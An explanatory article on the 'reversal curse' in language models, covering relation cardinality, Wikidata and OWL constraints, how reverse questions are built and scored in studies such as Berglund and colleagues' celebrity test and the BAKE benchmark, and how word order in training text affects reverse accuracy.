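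### The four cardinality classes

The cardinality of a relation is how many objects each subject can have and how many subjects each object can have. Russell was already writing about one-one, one-many and many-one relations in 1919. Machine-learning researchers have used four classes, these three and many-many, since *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) applied them to a knowledge base, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object.

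| Class | Objects per subject | Subjects per object | Fact as written | Reverse question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | At most one | At most one | Ben is the eldest child of Ana (counting only mothers) | Who is Ana's eldest child? | Ben |
| One-to-many | Can be several | At most one | Ana is the mother of Ben | Who is Ben's mother? | Ana |
| Many-to-one | At most one | Can be several | Ben has Ana as a mother | Who has Ana as a mother? | Ben, Carla |
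| Many-to-many | Can be several | Can be several | Ana is a parent of Ben | Who is a parent of Ben? | Ana, Ben's father |

Small changes in wording can move a fact from one class to another. Replacing "mother" with the more general "parent" means the reverse question no longer has a single answer, and changing "child" to "eldest child" gives it one again.

The labels "one-to-many" and "many-to-one" also swap when a writer states the relation from the other side. Mother to child is one-to-many, and child to mother is many-to-one. One-to-one and many-to-many relations keep their labels. So two papers that label "the mother relation" differently may agree about the facts and only start from different sides.

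In a reversal test, the order of the training sentence determines whether the reverse question can have more than one answer. Suppose Ana has two children, one of whom is Ben. If the text says "Ana is the mother of Ben", the reverse question asks for Ben's mother and has one answer, but if the text states the same fact as "Ben's mother is Ana", the reverse question asks for Ana's child and has two. The best-known example of the curse uses the second, less convenient order, since GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but had trouble naming him as her child.

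Bordes and colleagues classified relations by counting their subjects and objects rather than by what the relations mean. For each relation, they computed the average number of subjects per object and of objects per subject, and counted any average below 1.5 as "one". A relation with 1.2 subjects per object and 3.2 objects per subject was thus one-to-many. Their data came from Freebase, a large knowledge base of general facts. Of the 1,345 relations in the data, 26.2% were one-to-one, 22.7% one-to-many, 28.3% many-to-one and 22.8% many-to-many.

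On these figures, about half of the relations have a unique reverse answer. But these relations account for a much smaller share of individual facts, because many-to-many relations contain far more facts each. *STransE* (2016) reports that in the test portion of the same data, 1.4% of facts belonged to one-to-one relations, 8.9% to one-to-many relations, and 75.1% to many-to-many relations. So only about one in ten facts picked at random from that test portion would belong to a relation with a unique reverse answer.

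Even that figure is generous, because an average below 1.5 doesn't guarantee a single answer. If four objects have one subject each and a fifth has two, the average is 1.2, but the reverse question about the fifth has two answers. The knowledge base may also be incomplete, listing only one of a mother's three children.

Looser definitions cause further errors. The textbook *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls a relation one-to-one if most subjects appear with one object. "Has as a mother" would pass that test because every child has one mother, even though a mother can have several children. Labeling a relation one-to-one requires checking both the number of objects per subject and the number of subjects per object. The second check is the one that matters for a reverse question.

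### How knowledge bases record these properties

A tester who takes facts from a knowledge base can often look up how a relation behaves. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard for defining the terms of a knowledge base, lets its users declare that a relation has certain logical characteristics. Wikidata calls its relations properties and has its own system of constraints on them. *Formalizing and validating Wikidata's property constraints using SHACL and SPARQL* (Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues, 2024) lists 32 types of constraint and counts the Wikidata properties that used each one in February 2023. Four of these types correspond closely to declarations in OWL.

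| Rule | OWL declaration | Wikidata constraint | Wikidata properties using it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If R(a, b), then R(b, a) | Symmetric | Symmetric | 48 | Swapping the names |
| If R(a, b), then S(b, a), where S is the paired relation | Inverse | Inverse | 125 | Stating the converse |
| Each subject has at most one object | Functional | Single-value | 7,254 | One answer to the forward question |
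| Each object has at most one subject | Inverse-functional | Distinct-values | 7,462 | One answer to the reverse question |

Declaring a relation inverse-functional means that its reverse question has only one answer. For example, "mother of" is inverse-functional, and its converse, "has as a mother", is functional. Many of the Wikidata properties in the last two rows are identifiers, such as a footballer's FIFA player ID, which should belong to only one person.

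OWL and Wikidata use these rules differently. Software can draw conclusions from an OWL declaration. Suppose a knowledge base declares "mother of" inverse-functional and lists both Ana and Anna Silva as mothers of Ben. In OWL, different names can refer to the same person, so the software infers that Ana is Anna Silva. It reports a contradiction only if the knowledge base also states that they are different people. Ferranti and colleagues explain that Wikidata is not committed to OWL's formal meanings. A similar clash there would appear on a list of constraint violations for editors to check.

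Under Wikidata's *distinct-values constraint (Q21502410)*, a value is only "likely to be different from all other items". Peel (2022), in *Constraint-a-thon*, a talk for Wikidata editors, quotes the site's guidance that constraints are "hints, not firm restrictions". A distinct-values constraint is therefore good evidence that a reverse question has one answer, but the tester still has to check the particular fact.

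Declared inverses also need checking, because they can have the same problem as "son of". *Inverse Property*, an introduction by the consultancy Semantic Arts, correctly pairs having someone as a parent with having someone as a child. The manual for No Magic's design tool *Magic Concept Modeler 2024x* has an example that declares "has child" and "has biological mother" to be inverses. This works only if every parent in the data is a mother. If someone adds that Ben's father, Dan, has the child Ben, the declaration implies that Dan is Ben's biological mother.

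The Wikidata feature request has the same gap, since it would infer "Y has mother X" from "X has child Y". Another proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator notes that the inverse of "child" could be either "mother" or "father".

Sentences generated from a knowledge base can be false even when the stored fact is right. CityGraph's *child (P40)* relation, copied from Wikidata, lists "father of", "mother of", "has son" and "has daughter" as alternative names. A program that picked among these names at random could turn the correct record "Ana, child, Ben" into "Ana is the father of Ben".

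### Where real data break the rules

Most rules about how many subjects or objects a relation allows have exceptions. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* uses Shakespeare's works to show how one subject can have many objects. "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" has one answer, but "Who wrote *The Two Noble Kinsmen*?" has two, because Shakespeare wrote that play with John Fletcher. In data with many co-authored works, "wrote" is many-to-many.

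People can also share an office. Most countries have one head of state, but Andorra has two, so "Who is Andorra's head of state?" has two correct answers. Places can share a role too. Wikidata's single-value constraint allows a place only one capital at a time, but the Canary Islands are a listed exception because they have two.

Other rules hold only at a given time. The United States has two capitals in Wikidata, a former one and the present one. The constraint allows both because their start dates differ, and a simple query returns only the present one. The logical equivalent is a relation with a date, where R(a, b, t) means that a stood in R to b at time t. The uniqueness condition then applies only among subjects with the same t.

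The number of answers also depends on how the relation is defined. In the family example, "Who is Ben's mother?" has only one answer because "mother" means the woman who gave birth to him. If the word also covers adoptive mothers, a child can have two, and the relation becomes many-to-many. None of these exceptions makes the converse false. Shakespeare was still an author of the play even though Fletcher co-wrote it.

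### A procedure for any fact

These steps decide what follows from a relational fact, and they should come before any look at what the model produced:

1. Write the fact as R(a, b), with the item that comes first in the training sentence as a. Include in R any date or restriction that the sentence depends on. If the sentence is built around "is", first decide whether it states an identity.
2. Write out the exact statement or question under test. Go to step 3 for a statement with the same relation, step 4 for a statement with a different one and step 5 for a question.
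3. For the same relation, ask whether R is symmetric. If so, the swapped statement is true. If R is asymmetric, it is false. If R is neither, it is undetermined unless other facts settle it.
4. For a different relation, ask whether the new wording means exactly R⁻¹ or something weaker. If so, the statement is true. If the wording adds a condition, such as "son", "wife" or "only", check that condition separately. The statement is undetermined if nothing settles it.
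5. For a question, ask whether anything other than a could stand in R to b, in the world and not just in the training text. If not, a is the one correct answer. If so, a is still a correct answer, but the tester has to find the others or narrow the question until only a fits.

Jeon and colleagues give the example "The capital of France is Paris", with the reverse question "Which country has Paris as its capital?" France comes before Paris in the sentence, so R is "has as its capital". Swapping the names gives "Paris has France as its capital", which is false. The converse, "Paris is the capital of France", is true. The reverse question can have more than one answer for some cities, because two states can claim the same capital. Nicosia is the capital of Cyprus and also of Northern Cyprus, a breakaway state that only Turkey recognises. "France" is the only correct answer for Paris, but a reader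 knows that from geography, not from the training sentence alone.

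## Writing and scoring the reverse question

A model can reverse a fact correctly and still get no credit. If Ana has two children, Ben and Carla, and the answer key lists only Ben, the answer "Carla" counts as an error. The choice of facts, the wording of the question and the scoring rule can each lower a reverse score for reasons unrelated to reversal, and some scoring rules raise it instead. The best-known test using facts about real people illustrates most of these problems.

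### Naming celebrities' parents and children

Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb, a film and television database. GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs out of a possible 2,000. When they then gave GPT-4 the parent's name from each pair and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time.

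Berglund and colleagues illustrate the reverse question with "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", but they prompted the model with "Name a child of", followed by the parent's name. Any of the parent's children would be a correct answer, but only the celebrity's name counted as a success. To allow for siblings, they asked each question ten times, at a setting that lets the answers vary, and required the celebrity's name to come up at least once.

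This rule is generous. A model that names the celebrity a quarter of the time has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, chance of doing so at least once in ten tries, so a parent with four equally likely children would rarely be scored as a failure. The paper also reports a second GPT-4 score of 28% on the child questions. For GPT-3.5 the authors averaged over the ten answers, and the 28% is probably the same kind of average. If so, GPT-4 rarely spread its answers among siblings. When it named the celebrity at all, it did so in about 85% of its answers, and for most parents it never did.

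Asking a model ten times to name a parent's child doesn't help if the expected child has a much more famous sibling. A model that always names the sibling gives ten correct answers and gets no credit. Scoring against a full list of each parent's children would solve this.

### Selection, refusals and ambiguous names

GPT-4 supplied the pairs itself, so its score for naming the parent on those pairs is 100% by construction, and comparing that with 28% would exaggerate the gap. Comparing 79% with 33% is fairer, but the 79% covers all 2,000 possible pairs and the 33% covers only the 1,573 for which GPT-4 could already name the parent. Including the other 427 would not close the gap, because GPT-4's score for naming the child over all 2,000 would be 26% if it missed all of them and 47% if it got all of them right.

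The starting list matters more, because every pair begins with a celebrity and most celebrities' parents are obscure. A list of famous parents and their obscure children might show a smaller gap, or one in the opposite direction. Berglund and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training text rarely put the parent's name before the child's.

Refusals are another possible cause. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, and Berglund and colleagues accept that this could have lowered its score. The prompt may have added to the refusals. It instructed GPT-4 to answer "I don't know" if it didn't know, and one of its three worked examples gave that answer to a question about a Kathy Pratt. The only example that asked for someone's child asked about Barack Obama, so no example went from an obscure parent to a famous child. A tester can check for this by counting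 "I don't know" separately from wrong names.

To deal with refusals, Berglund and colleagues also tested Llama-1 base models, which had been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions or decline requests. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child. The prompt also included an obscure parent with a famous child, Karen Lawrence and the actor Jennifer Lawrence. But each model was scored by the probability it gave to the one expected name, so a model that divided its probability equally among four siblings could get at most 25%. Siblings could therefore still explain the Llama results, though refusals could not. Refusals could still explain GPT-4's results, since giving it ten tries mostly dealt with the sibling problem alone. Two separate flaws would have to bias the results in the same direction to explain both, so the gap is probably real.

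The Tom Cruise example is weaker than the experiment it illustrates. *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, a LessWrong post by Berglund, Tong and colleagues, noted that other prompts could sometimes get GPT-4 to answer the reverse question. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt called the example bad because Cruise's mother goes by different names, though he thought most of the other pairs worked. A co-author agreed that it was "not well chosen" and said they hadn't known about the names when they published. A model may therefore fail to answer because it hasn't linked the two names, as with Cicero and Tully, rather than because the fact is reversed.

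Another commenter replying to Berglund and colleagues pointed out that many people can share an ordinary name. Someone who asks about "Tom Cruise" almost certainly means the actor, but several women may be called Mary Lee Pfeiffer. If a name is common, the reverse question should include a detail that identifies the person without giving away the answer.

Names can also make a reverse question too easy. "Name a child of Karen Lawrence" reveals the child's likely surname, so a model could guess the most famous Lawrence it knows. The authors therefore recommended testing with less famous celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents', such as the actor Gabriel Macht. They also advised asking the two questions in separate conversations and keeping the child's name out of the second, since a model can easily reverse a fact that is already in its prompt.

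Even if obscure names are harder to produce than famous ones, that can't explain why the models did worse on the child question. The obscure name is the answer to the parent question, so the parent question would be the harder one.

### Fitting the question to the relation

Model editing changes a single fact in a trained model without retraining the whole model. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark called BAKE, which tests whether an edited model can also give the new fact in reverse. Each edit replaces a true statement with a false one. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" might become "Paris is the capital of England". The reverse question is then "What is the capital of England?", and the expected answer is "Paris".

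Xu and colleagues asked both an open question and a yes/no question when the relation allows only one reverse answer, and only a yes/no question when it allows several. Their example of the second case is the fact that Kafka wrote *The Trial*. "Kafka has written ..." has many right answers, including *The Metamorphosis* and *The Castle*, but "Did Kafka write *The Trial*?" has only one. BAKE has 4,694 edits with a single reverse answer, covering 25 relations, and 3,184 with several, covering 20.

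Even this sorting leaves some faulty questions. BAKE treats "spouse" as a relation with a unique reverse answer. In one of its examples, the edit changes Hazel Hawke's husband from former Australian prime minister Bob Hawke to Norodom Sihanouk. To check that the edit hasn't changed other facts, the same example includes a question about the spouse of Blanche d'Alpuget, who also married Bob Hawke. An open question about Bob Hawke's wife would therefore have two correct answers unless it specified a date.

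The table shows results for Meta's LLaMA-3 8B under four editing methods. One is ordinary fine-tuning. AlphaEdit changes the weights but is designed to leave other facts undisturbed, and WISE stores edits in an added memory. IKE leaves the model unchanged and puts the new fact into the prompt with worked examples.

| Editing method | Forward | Open reverse question | Yes/no, unique reverse answer | Yes/no, several reverse answers |
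|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.41% | 0.26% | 9.37% | 13.35% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45% | 0.88% | 30.24% | 40.54% |
| WISE | 98.58% | 4.08% | 41.22% | 50.01% |
| IKE | 97.99% | 51.78% | 76.83% | 73.98% |

An edited model could reverse a new fact and still give the old answer to the reverse question, which might explain AlphaEdit's 0.88%. The edit gives England a second capital without removing the first, and Xu and colleagues kept only edits for which the unedited model already gave the old answer, such as "London". If the edited model had reversed the fact, though, the probability of "Paris" should have risen. When Xu and colleagues measured the probabilities of the new answers in LLaMA-3 8B, most methods had left them unchanged or lowered them, although IKE had raised them.

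Competition from old facts seems to explain much of IKE's shortfall. With IKE, the model gave the new answer in about half of the first 1,000 edits, and most of its errors were the old answer. Berglund and colleagues reported near-perfect reversals of facts in the prompt, but those facts were about invented people, about whom the model had no earlier facts.

The correct answer to every yes/no question is "yes", so 50% is not the score to expect from chance, and a model that said "yes" to everything would score 100%. The unedited models scored 0% because Xu and colleagues had removed any new fact that a model already accepted. AlphaEdit's rise from 0% to 40.54% on relations with several reverse answers means that the edits changed many replies, but a model that had only become readier to say "yes" would show the same rise. Adding an equal number of questions with the answer "no", such as whether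 Kafka wrote a book that no edit had attributed to him, would distinguish this from learning the reversed facts.

A yes/no question also puts both items in the prompt. If a model has learned "*The Trial* is by Kafka", it can recall the author from the title and say "yes" without having to recall the book from Kafka's name. This may be why every method in the table did better on yes/no questions than on open ones.

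### What each scoring rule measures

A score means little without its chance level, the score that a model would get by guessing.

| Scoring rule | Chance level | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | One divided by the number of plausible answers | Other correct answers and other wordings |
| Any correct answer | The number of correct answers divided by the number of plausible ones | Correct answers that the tester's list omits, and whether the model knows more than one |
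| Yes/no | 50%, if half the right answers are "no" | Whether the model could produce the answer unaided |
| Multiple choice | 25% with four options | Whether the model could produce the answer unaided, and facts it can state only without the options |
| Likelihood test | The correct answer beats a random one half the time | Whether the model would ever give the answer |

#### Names and descriptions

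Exact match works much better for names than for descriptions. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented celebrities and asked questions in the same order as the training text. The largest GPT-3 model scored 96.7% when the answer was a name and 50.0% when it was a description. The researchers attribute part of this difference to the scoring, because a name normally has one form while a description can be worded correctly in many ways. In another run, they gave a small GPT-3 model 100 wordings of each fact instead of 30, and it scored 99.9% on names and 9.8% on descriptions. The 9.8% doesn't show that the model failed to learn the other descriptions, since it may have worded some of them differently.

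A reversal test scored by exact match should put the name first in training, so that the reverse question asks for a name. If the answer has to be a description, the tester needs a looser rule. One option is ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the expected answer's words that appear in the model's response. This gives partial credit for a reworded answer, but it also gives credit for common words such as "the" and "of", and a long response is more likely to contain the expected words.

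#### Multiple choice

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) used that looser rule to score open questions and compared the results with multiple choice. They fine-tuned six chat models on the same invented celebrities. In one group of facts the name always came first, and in the other the description did. They then asked about every fact in both directions, both as an open question and as multiple choice with four options from the same group. The table gives the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, and the other five models showed the same pattern.

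| Order in training | Question | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Forward: gives the name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Reverse: gives the description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Forward: gives the description | 86.1% | 31.4% |
| Description first | Reverse: gives the name | 4.9% | 28.1% |

With name-first facts, the model almost never produced the right name from a description, but it picked the right name from four options 78.3% of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the link between person and description but is weak at recalling facts backwards. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) also take this result as a sign that the problem may be retrieving the fact rather than storing it.

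A simpler reading is that multiple choice turns the reverse question into a forward one. The four options are names, so the model can take each name, recall its description and compare that with the question. A follow-up by Lin and colleagues, which asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, supports this. On reverse questions about name-first facts, between 82% and 97% of the facts the models wrote had a name as the subject.

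Lin and colleagues consider a related objection, that a model could pick the right option merely because the name and description had appeared together in training. They reply that the description-first facts also paired names with descriptions, yet the models did little better than chance on them. This answers the objection well, but forward recall predicts both results. A model trained only from descriptions to names can't recall the descriptions if it starts from the names. One of their models learned that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. When it had to choose among four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and picked him.

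Multiple choice can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability. Models got credit on reverse questions that they may have answered from forward memory, and they scored close to chance on forward questions that they could answer well without options. Longer training didn't fix the low forward scores. When Lin and colleagues trained on description-first facts for 20 passes through the data instead of three, multiple-choice accuracy stayed near 25%.

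#### Chance levels

The chance level depends on what a guesser could already know. Berglund and colleagues trained on 30 facts that put the description before the name, so a model that had learned only the list of names would guess the right name 3.3% of the time.

A model is more likely to guess the right name when a test uses fewer names. A commenter on the LessWrong post by Berglund and colleagues described an experiment in which fine-tuning on an invented fact about Tom Cruise seemed to produce a reversal. A co-author of the post replied that the experiment used only one name, so training might simply have made the model more likely to say "Tom Cruise" whatever the question. In such a test, a model could score 100% without linking the name to the description. A tester can rule this out by training on many names and checking that the model answers each description with the matching name.

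Kim and colleagues chose their chance level carefully. They trained models on invented families of ten people, then used probes, simple statistical tools that read information from a model's internal activity, to identify relatives. They set the chance level at one third, not the one in ten expected from a random guess within a family. A probe that detected only the family and the relation would still narrow the choice to three people, such as the family's three husbands, without using any information about whose husband the question meant. The same reasoning applies to celebrities, because a guesser who knows that children often share a parent's surname will do better than one who guesses at random.

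#### The likelihood test

The likelihood test can detect a link too weak to change the model's answer, such as one that raises the correct name's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. A negative result on this test is therefore stronger evidence of failure than a wrong answer.

A positive result is harder to interpret, because some names are more probable than others whatever the question. The random names should come from the same training set as the correct one, as they did in Berglund and colleagues' test. For real families, they should also share the parent's surname. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, which the developers of commercial models don't always provide.

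### One parent, four children

Suppose Dora has four children, Emil, Freya, Gus and Hana, and a model has learned each fact in the form "Emil's mother is Dora". When a tester asks the model to name a child of Dora, it gives Freya a probability of 30%, Emil and Gus 20% each, Hana 10%, and 20 unrelated names 1% each. The tester's answer key lists only Emil, except under the "any correct answer" rule, where it lists all four children.

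In the table, a random answer is one drawn according to the model's probabilities. For multiple choice, the model picks the option to which it assigns the highest probability. The last column shows the score for guessing blindly among the 24 names, the options, or the two names compared.

| Scoring rule | Model's result | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, most probable answer | Wrong (Freya) | 4% |
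| Exact match, one random answer | 20% | 4% |
| Exact match, at least one of ten random answers | 89% | 35% |
| Any correct answer, most probable answer | Right (Freya) | 17% |
| Any correct answer, one random answer | 80% | 17% |
| Multiple choice, Emil and three unrelated names | Right (Emil) | 25% |
| Multiple choice, Emil, Freya and two unrelated names | Wrong (Freya) | 25% |
| Likelihood test, Emil against an unrelated name | Passes, 20% to 1% | 50% |

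We can't tell from the model's probabilities how it would answer a yes/no question. "Is Emil a child of Dora?" is a different prompt, and the model could answer it from the sentence it learned about Emil without reversing the fact.

The same model can score anything from zero to full marks, depending on the scoring rule. The "any correct answer" rule is the fairest, since four out of five of the model's answers name one of Dora's children. A tester who also wants to know whether the model has linked all four children to Dora can check each child separately with the likelihood test.

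Allowing ten tries raises a low exact-match score, but it also raises the score for blind guessing from 4% to 35%. This increase matters in an experiment with a few dozen invented names, but hardly at all in one with thousands of real names.

A model that knew the family perfectly and named one of the four children at random would name Emil only 25% of the time. If it always answered "Who is Emil's mother?" correctly, a tester comparing exact-match scores would see 100% against 25% and might report a reversal failure that hadn't happened.

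## Allowing for how often each direction appears in text

For many facts, writers nearly always put the same item first. An article about Tom Cruise may mention that his mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but few articles begin with her. The direction frequency of a fact is how often people write it with A before B compared with B before A. A lopsided direction frequency can produce a low reverse score even when the reversal is valid, the question has one answer and the scoring is fair. Before calling that score a failure to infer, a tester has to work out how much of it is expected from the direction frequency in the training text.

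### Why a true sentence can be improbable

A language model assigns probabilities to text, not to facts. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" are both true, but a writer is much less likely to produce the second. The probability of a sentence that names B and then A is the product of two factors:

P(B, then A) = P(B comes first) × P(A follows, given that B came first)

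Suppose one sentence in ten million starts with the mother's name, and her son's name always follows. The whole sentence then has a probability of one in ten million, but anyone who knows the pattern and is given the mother's name can complete it with certainty. The sentence's rarity explains why a model seldom produces it unprompted, but a reverse question supplies the mother's name, so rarity alone doesn't explain why a model can't finish the sentence.

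### Two cases worked with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule relates the probability of B given A to the probability of A given B:

P(B | A) = P(A | B) × P(B) / P(A)

P(A) is the share of sentences that mention A, and P(B | A) is the share of those sentences that also mention B. If at least one sentence mentions both, P(B | A) equals P(A | B) only when A and B appear in the same number of sentences.

For the first case, imagine 20 fathers who all have the name John Miller. Each has one child, and the training text mentions each father in ten sentences, always together with that child, who appears nowhere else. One of the children is Lena. Every sentence about Lena names John Miller, so P(John Miller | Lena) = 1. The name John Miller appears in 200 sentences and Lena appears in ten of them, which gives:

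P(Lena | John Miller) = 1 × 10/200 = 0.05

A predictor is well calibrated if the things to which it gives a 5% probability happen 5% of the time. A well-calibrated predictor can give the right name a probability of 100% when asked for Lena's father, but can give Lena no more than 5% when asked for John Miller's child. The lower probability is not a logical error, because the question doesn't specify which John Miller.

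A tester can recognise this situation. The predictor gives Lena a probability of 5%, far above that of a random name, so it passes the likelihood test. Given ten tries, as Berglund and colleagues allowed for celebrities, it would name her at least once about 40% of the time. Adding a detail that identifies her father, such as his home town, would raise her probability towards 100%.

In the second case, a film star appears in 10,000 sentences. The star's mother appears in only ten, always with the star. The share of the star's sentences that mention the mother is 10/10,000, or 0.001. Bayes' rule then gives the other direction:

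P(star | mother) = 0.001 × 10,000/10 = 1

Judging by co-occurrence alone, the reverse question should therefore be easier, because the mother's name is linked to one person, while the star's name is also linked to films, colleagues and spouses. If the forward question includes the word "mother", only ten of the 10,000 sentences are relevant, so the forward probability also rises to 1 and the two directions tie. Neither calculation predicts the GPT-4 result, in which the model named the parent far more often than the child.

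One commenter on Berglund and colleagues' LessWrong post expected people to find the reverse question easier too, because they can recognise many names they couldn't recall. The commenter guessed that more people could answer "Who was born in Ulm?" than "Where was Einstein born?", even though "Einstein was born in Ulm" is the more common sentence.

A left-to-right model learns to predict the second name in a sentence from the first, whereas the calculation above ignores their order. If all ten sentences put the star first, training teaches the model ten times to predict the mother after the star and never to predict the star after the mother. These are different events, and Bayes' rule can't give the frequency of one order from the frequency of the other. A model could therefore match its training text perfectly and still have no settled answer to the reverse question. To get one, it would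 have to use a more general pattern, such as people's tendency to write facts in both orders.

### Whether "A is B" makes "B is A" more likely

Berglund and colleagues claim that text does have this tendency. To state the claim formally, take a name n and a description d that the training text pairs as "n is d". Then take another name n′ and another description d′ from the same text and pair them at random. The claim is:

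P("d is n") > P("d′ is n′")

In words, the reverse of a pairing that occurs in the text is more probable than the reverse of a random pairing. This claim is modest, because random pairings hardly ever appear in text and a few genuine reversals would be enough to make it true. The paper supports it with an example about Tereshkova rather than a count. The 2023 LessWrong version describes the reversed sentence as "more likely to appear", and the final paper changes this to "intuitively more likely to appear".

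#### The missing sentence as evidence

Some critics replied that if "B is A" never appears, its absence is also evidence. One LessWrong commenter imagined 20,000 people saying that A is B and none saying that B is A. A reader would infer that something discourages people from writing the second sentence, and a model that imitates people would avoid it too.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of sentences. Suppose writers state a typical reversible fact in its less common order one time in ten, each choosing independently. The chance that none of n sentences uses that order is then 0.9ⁿ. For the ten sentences about the star's mother, the chance is 35%, so the order's absence is weak evidence. The chance is about 4% for 30 sentences, the number of wordings of each fact in Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuning, and practically zero for 20,000. The objection is therefore strong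 for facts that people write constantly but weak for facts about celebrities' obscure parents.

The absence of "B is A" from text is evidence against A as the continuation when text often starts with B and continues with something else. If text never starts with B, the absence shows only that writers don't start there, and A may still be the best guess when someone does.

A model that had learned to avoid "B is A" should give the correct name a lower probability than a random name. In 11 of Berglund and colleagues' 12 fine-tuning runs, the correct names had a slightly lower average score than random names, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in any run. The runs also all used the same 30 facts, so they aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence.

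Another commenter pointed out that many reversals sound odd. "H2O is a molecule" sounds normal, but "a molecule is H2O" doesn't, and people who rate a model's answers would mark it down. That example is about class membership, so it doesn't apply to identity statements. Owain Evans, who managed the research, replied that translation is an intermediate case. "A is translated as B" isn't strictly symmetric, but it should still make "B is translated as A" more likely, and Evans cited evidence that models don't learn this either.

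#### Whether anyone asks about the obscure person

One commenter made a different criticism, that the missing sentences don't matter. In this view, no one cares about Tom Cruise's mother in her own right, so no one asks who her son is and models don't learn the answer. If people began to care, the reversed fact would appear in the training text, and a large model might memorise it from a single example.

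Evans agreed that facts people care about are more likely to appear in both orders, and the authors concluded elsewhere in the thread that the reversal curse is probably not a big problem in practice. But Evans gave scientific research as an exception, since an important fact can be scarce in text because it is new, underrated or misunderstood.

The exception is a good one, because a model that helps with research has to use findings that few people have written about. The criticism also doesn't settle whether a model has failed to reverse a fact, since it concerns how much such a failure matters.

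### Which documents affect an answer

The evidence Evans cited comes from influence functions, which estimate how much a model's probability for a given answer would change if its training gave slightly more weight to a particular document. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt was "The first President of the United States was" and the answer was "George Washington", the most influential documents consistently mentioned the office before the name.

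That could just reflect how people write about Washington. To test the effect of word order, the researchers wrote sentences about an invented country, the Republic of Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff, and calculated each sentence's influence. Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came after the office. Putting the name first reduced their influence considerably.

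The flipped sentence retained some influence, apparently because containing the name "Zorald Pfaff" made that name a more probable answer. The influence didn't change when the researchers deleted the phrase about the presidency, so it didn't come from the fact the sentence stated. A sentence about an invented substance called gleem gave the same result.

Translation followed the same pattern. When a prompt asked for a Mandarin translation of an English passage, the 100 most influential documents mostly had English text followed by its Mandarin translation. Grosse and colleagues report that putting the Mandarin first cut a document's influence at least tenfold. In the one example they print in full, the score fell only about fourfold, from 0.116 to 0.030. But the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so most of the remaining influence didn't depend on the pairing.

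They suggest a mechanism based on the series of layers through which the model processes text. The lower layers represent the words already received, and the upper layers work out the detailed prediction of the next word. A name at the start of a sentence therefore mainly affects the lower layers, while the same name at the end mainly affects the upper ones. Adjusting one set doesn't directly adjust the other.

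If these estimates are right, predictions of reverse accuracy should use the number of sentences that put the mother first, not the total that mention both her and the star. A few sentences that start with the mother could help a model answer the reverse question more than a thousand that start with the star.

Influence functions describe small changes around the finished model's weights, so they could miss learning that builds up over training. Grosse and colleagues accept that models might learn to generalise across word orders in a way their method doesn't detect. The models were also private, as Berglund and colleagues note.

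### Counts in open text

Counting how often the same fact appears in each order would establish how unbalanced real text is. The closest substitute is counting how often each name appears.

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) counts how often people and places appear in Dolma, the 11-terabyte text collection used to train the OLMo family of open models. It then tests symmetric relations, such as marriage, by asking about the same fact in both orders. For example, one OLMo model accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego.

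The table shows how often OLMo2-32B answered "yes" to "Is X married to Y?" when one spouse appeared at least 100,000 times in Dolma and the other appeared less often.

| Mentions of the less famous spouse | Famous spouse named first | Less famous spouse named first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |

The gap shrinks as the less famous spouse becomes better known. When both spouses appeared at least 100,000 times, the model accepted 66.6% of marriages in the order that Wikidata recorded and 67.3% in the reverse order, not a significant difference. Siblings and twinned towns showed similar patterns. For places that share a border, the gap was small and often not significant.

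He and colleagues suggest that text usually makes the famous person the subject and therefore names that person first. This is plausible, but they counted how often each name appeared, not which came first, so their data don't test it directly. As with Xu and colleagues' yes/no questions, the correct answer was always "yes", so a model that was just more likely to say "yes" when a question began with a famous name would produce the same gap.

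The average result for couples in which both spouses are famous could also hide large gaps, because the spouse Wikidata lists first may not be the one usually named first in text. Some couples could have a large gap in one direction and others in the opposite direction, and these would offset each other in the average.

### How far frequency explains the celebrity gap

Berglund and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's training text rarely named the parent before the child, but they couldn't check because OpenAI hasn't published that text. They call their conclusions from the celebrity test tentative.

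A study that changed the order of the training text further supports their explanation. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on ordinary text together with reversed text. Most of the reversed text had its words in the opposite order, and the researchers kept names intact in 5% of it. This significantly improved the models' ability to name a celebrity from a parent, which had been the harder direction. Reversing a document adds no new pairs of names, so the improvement suggests that the difficulty came from written order rather than co-occurrence.

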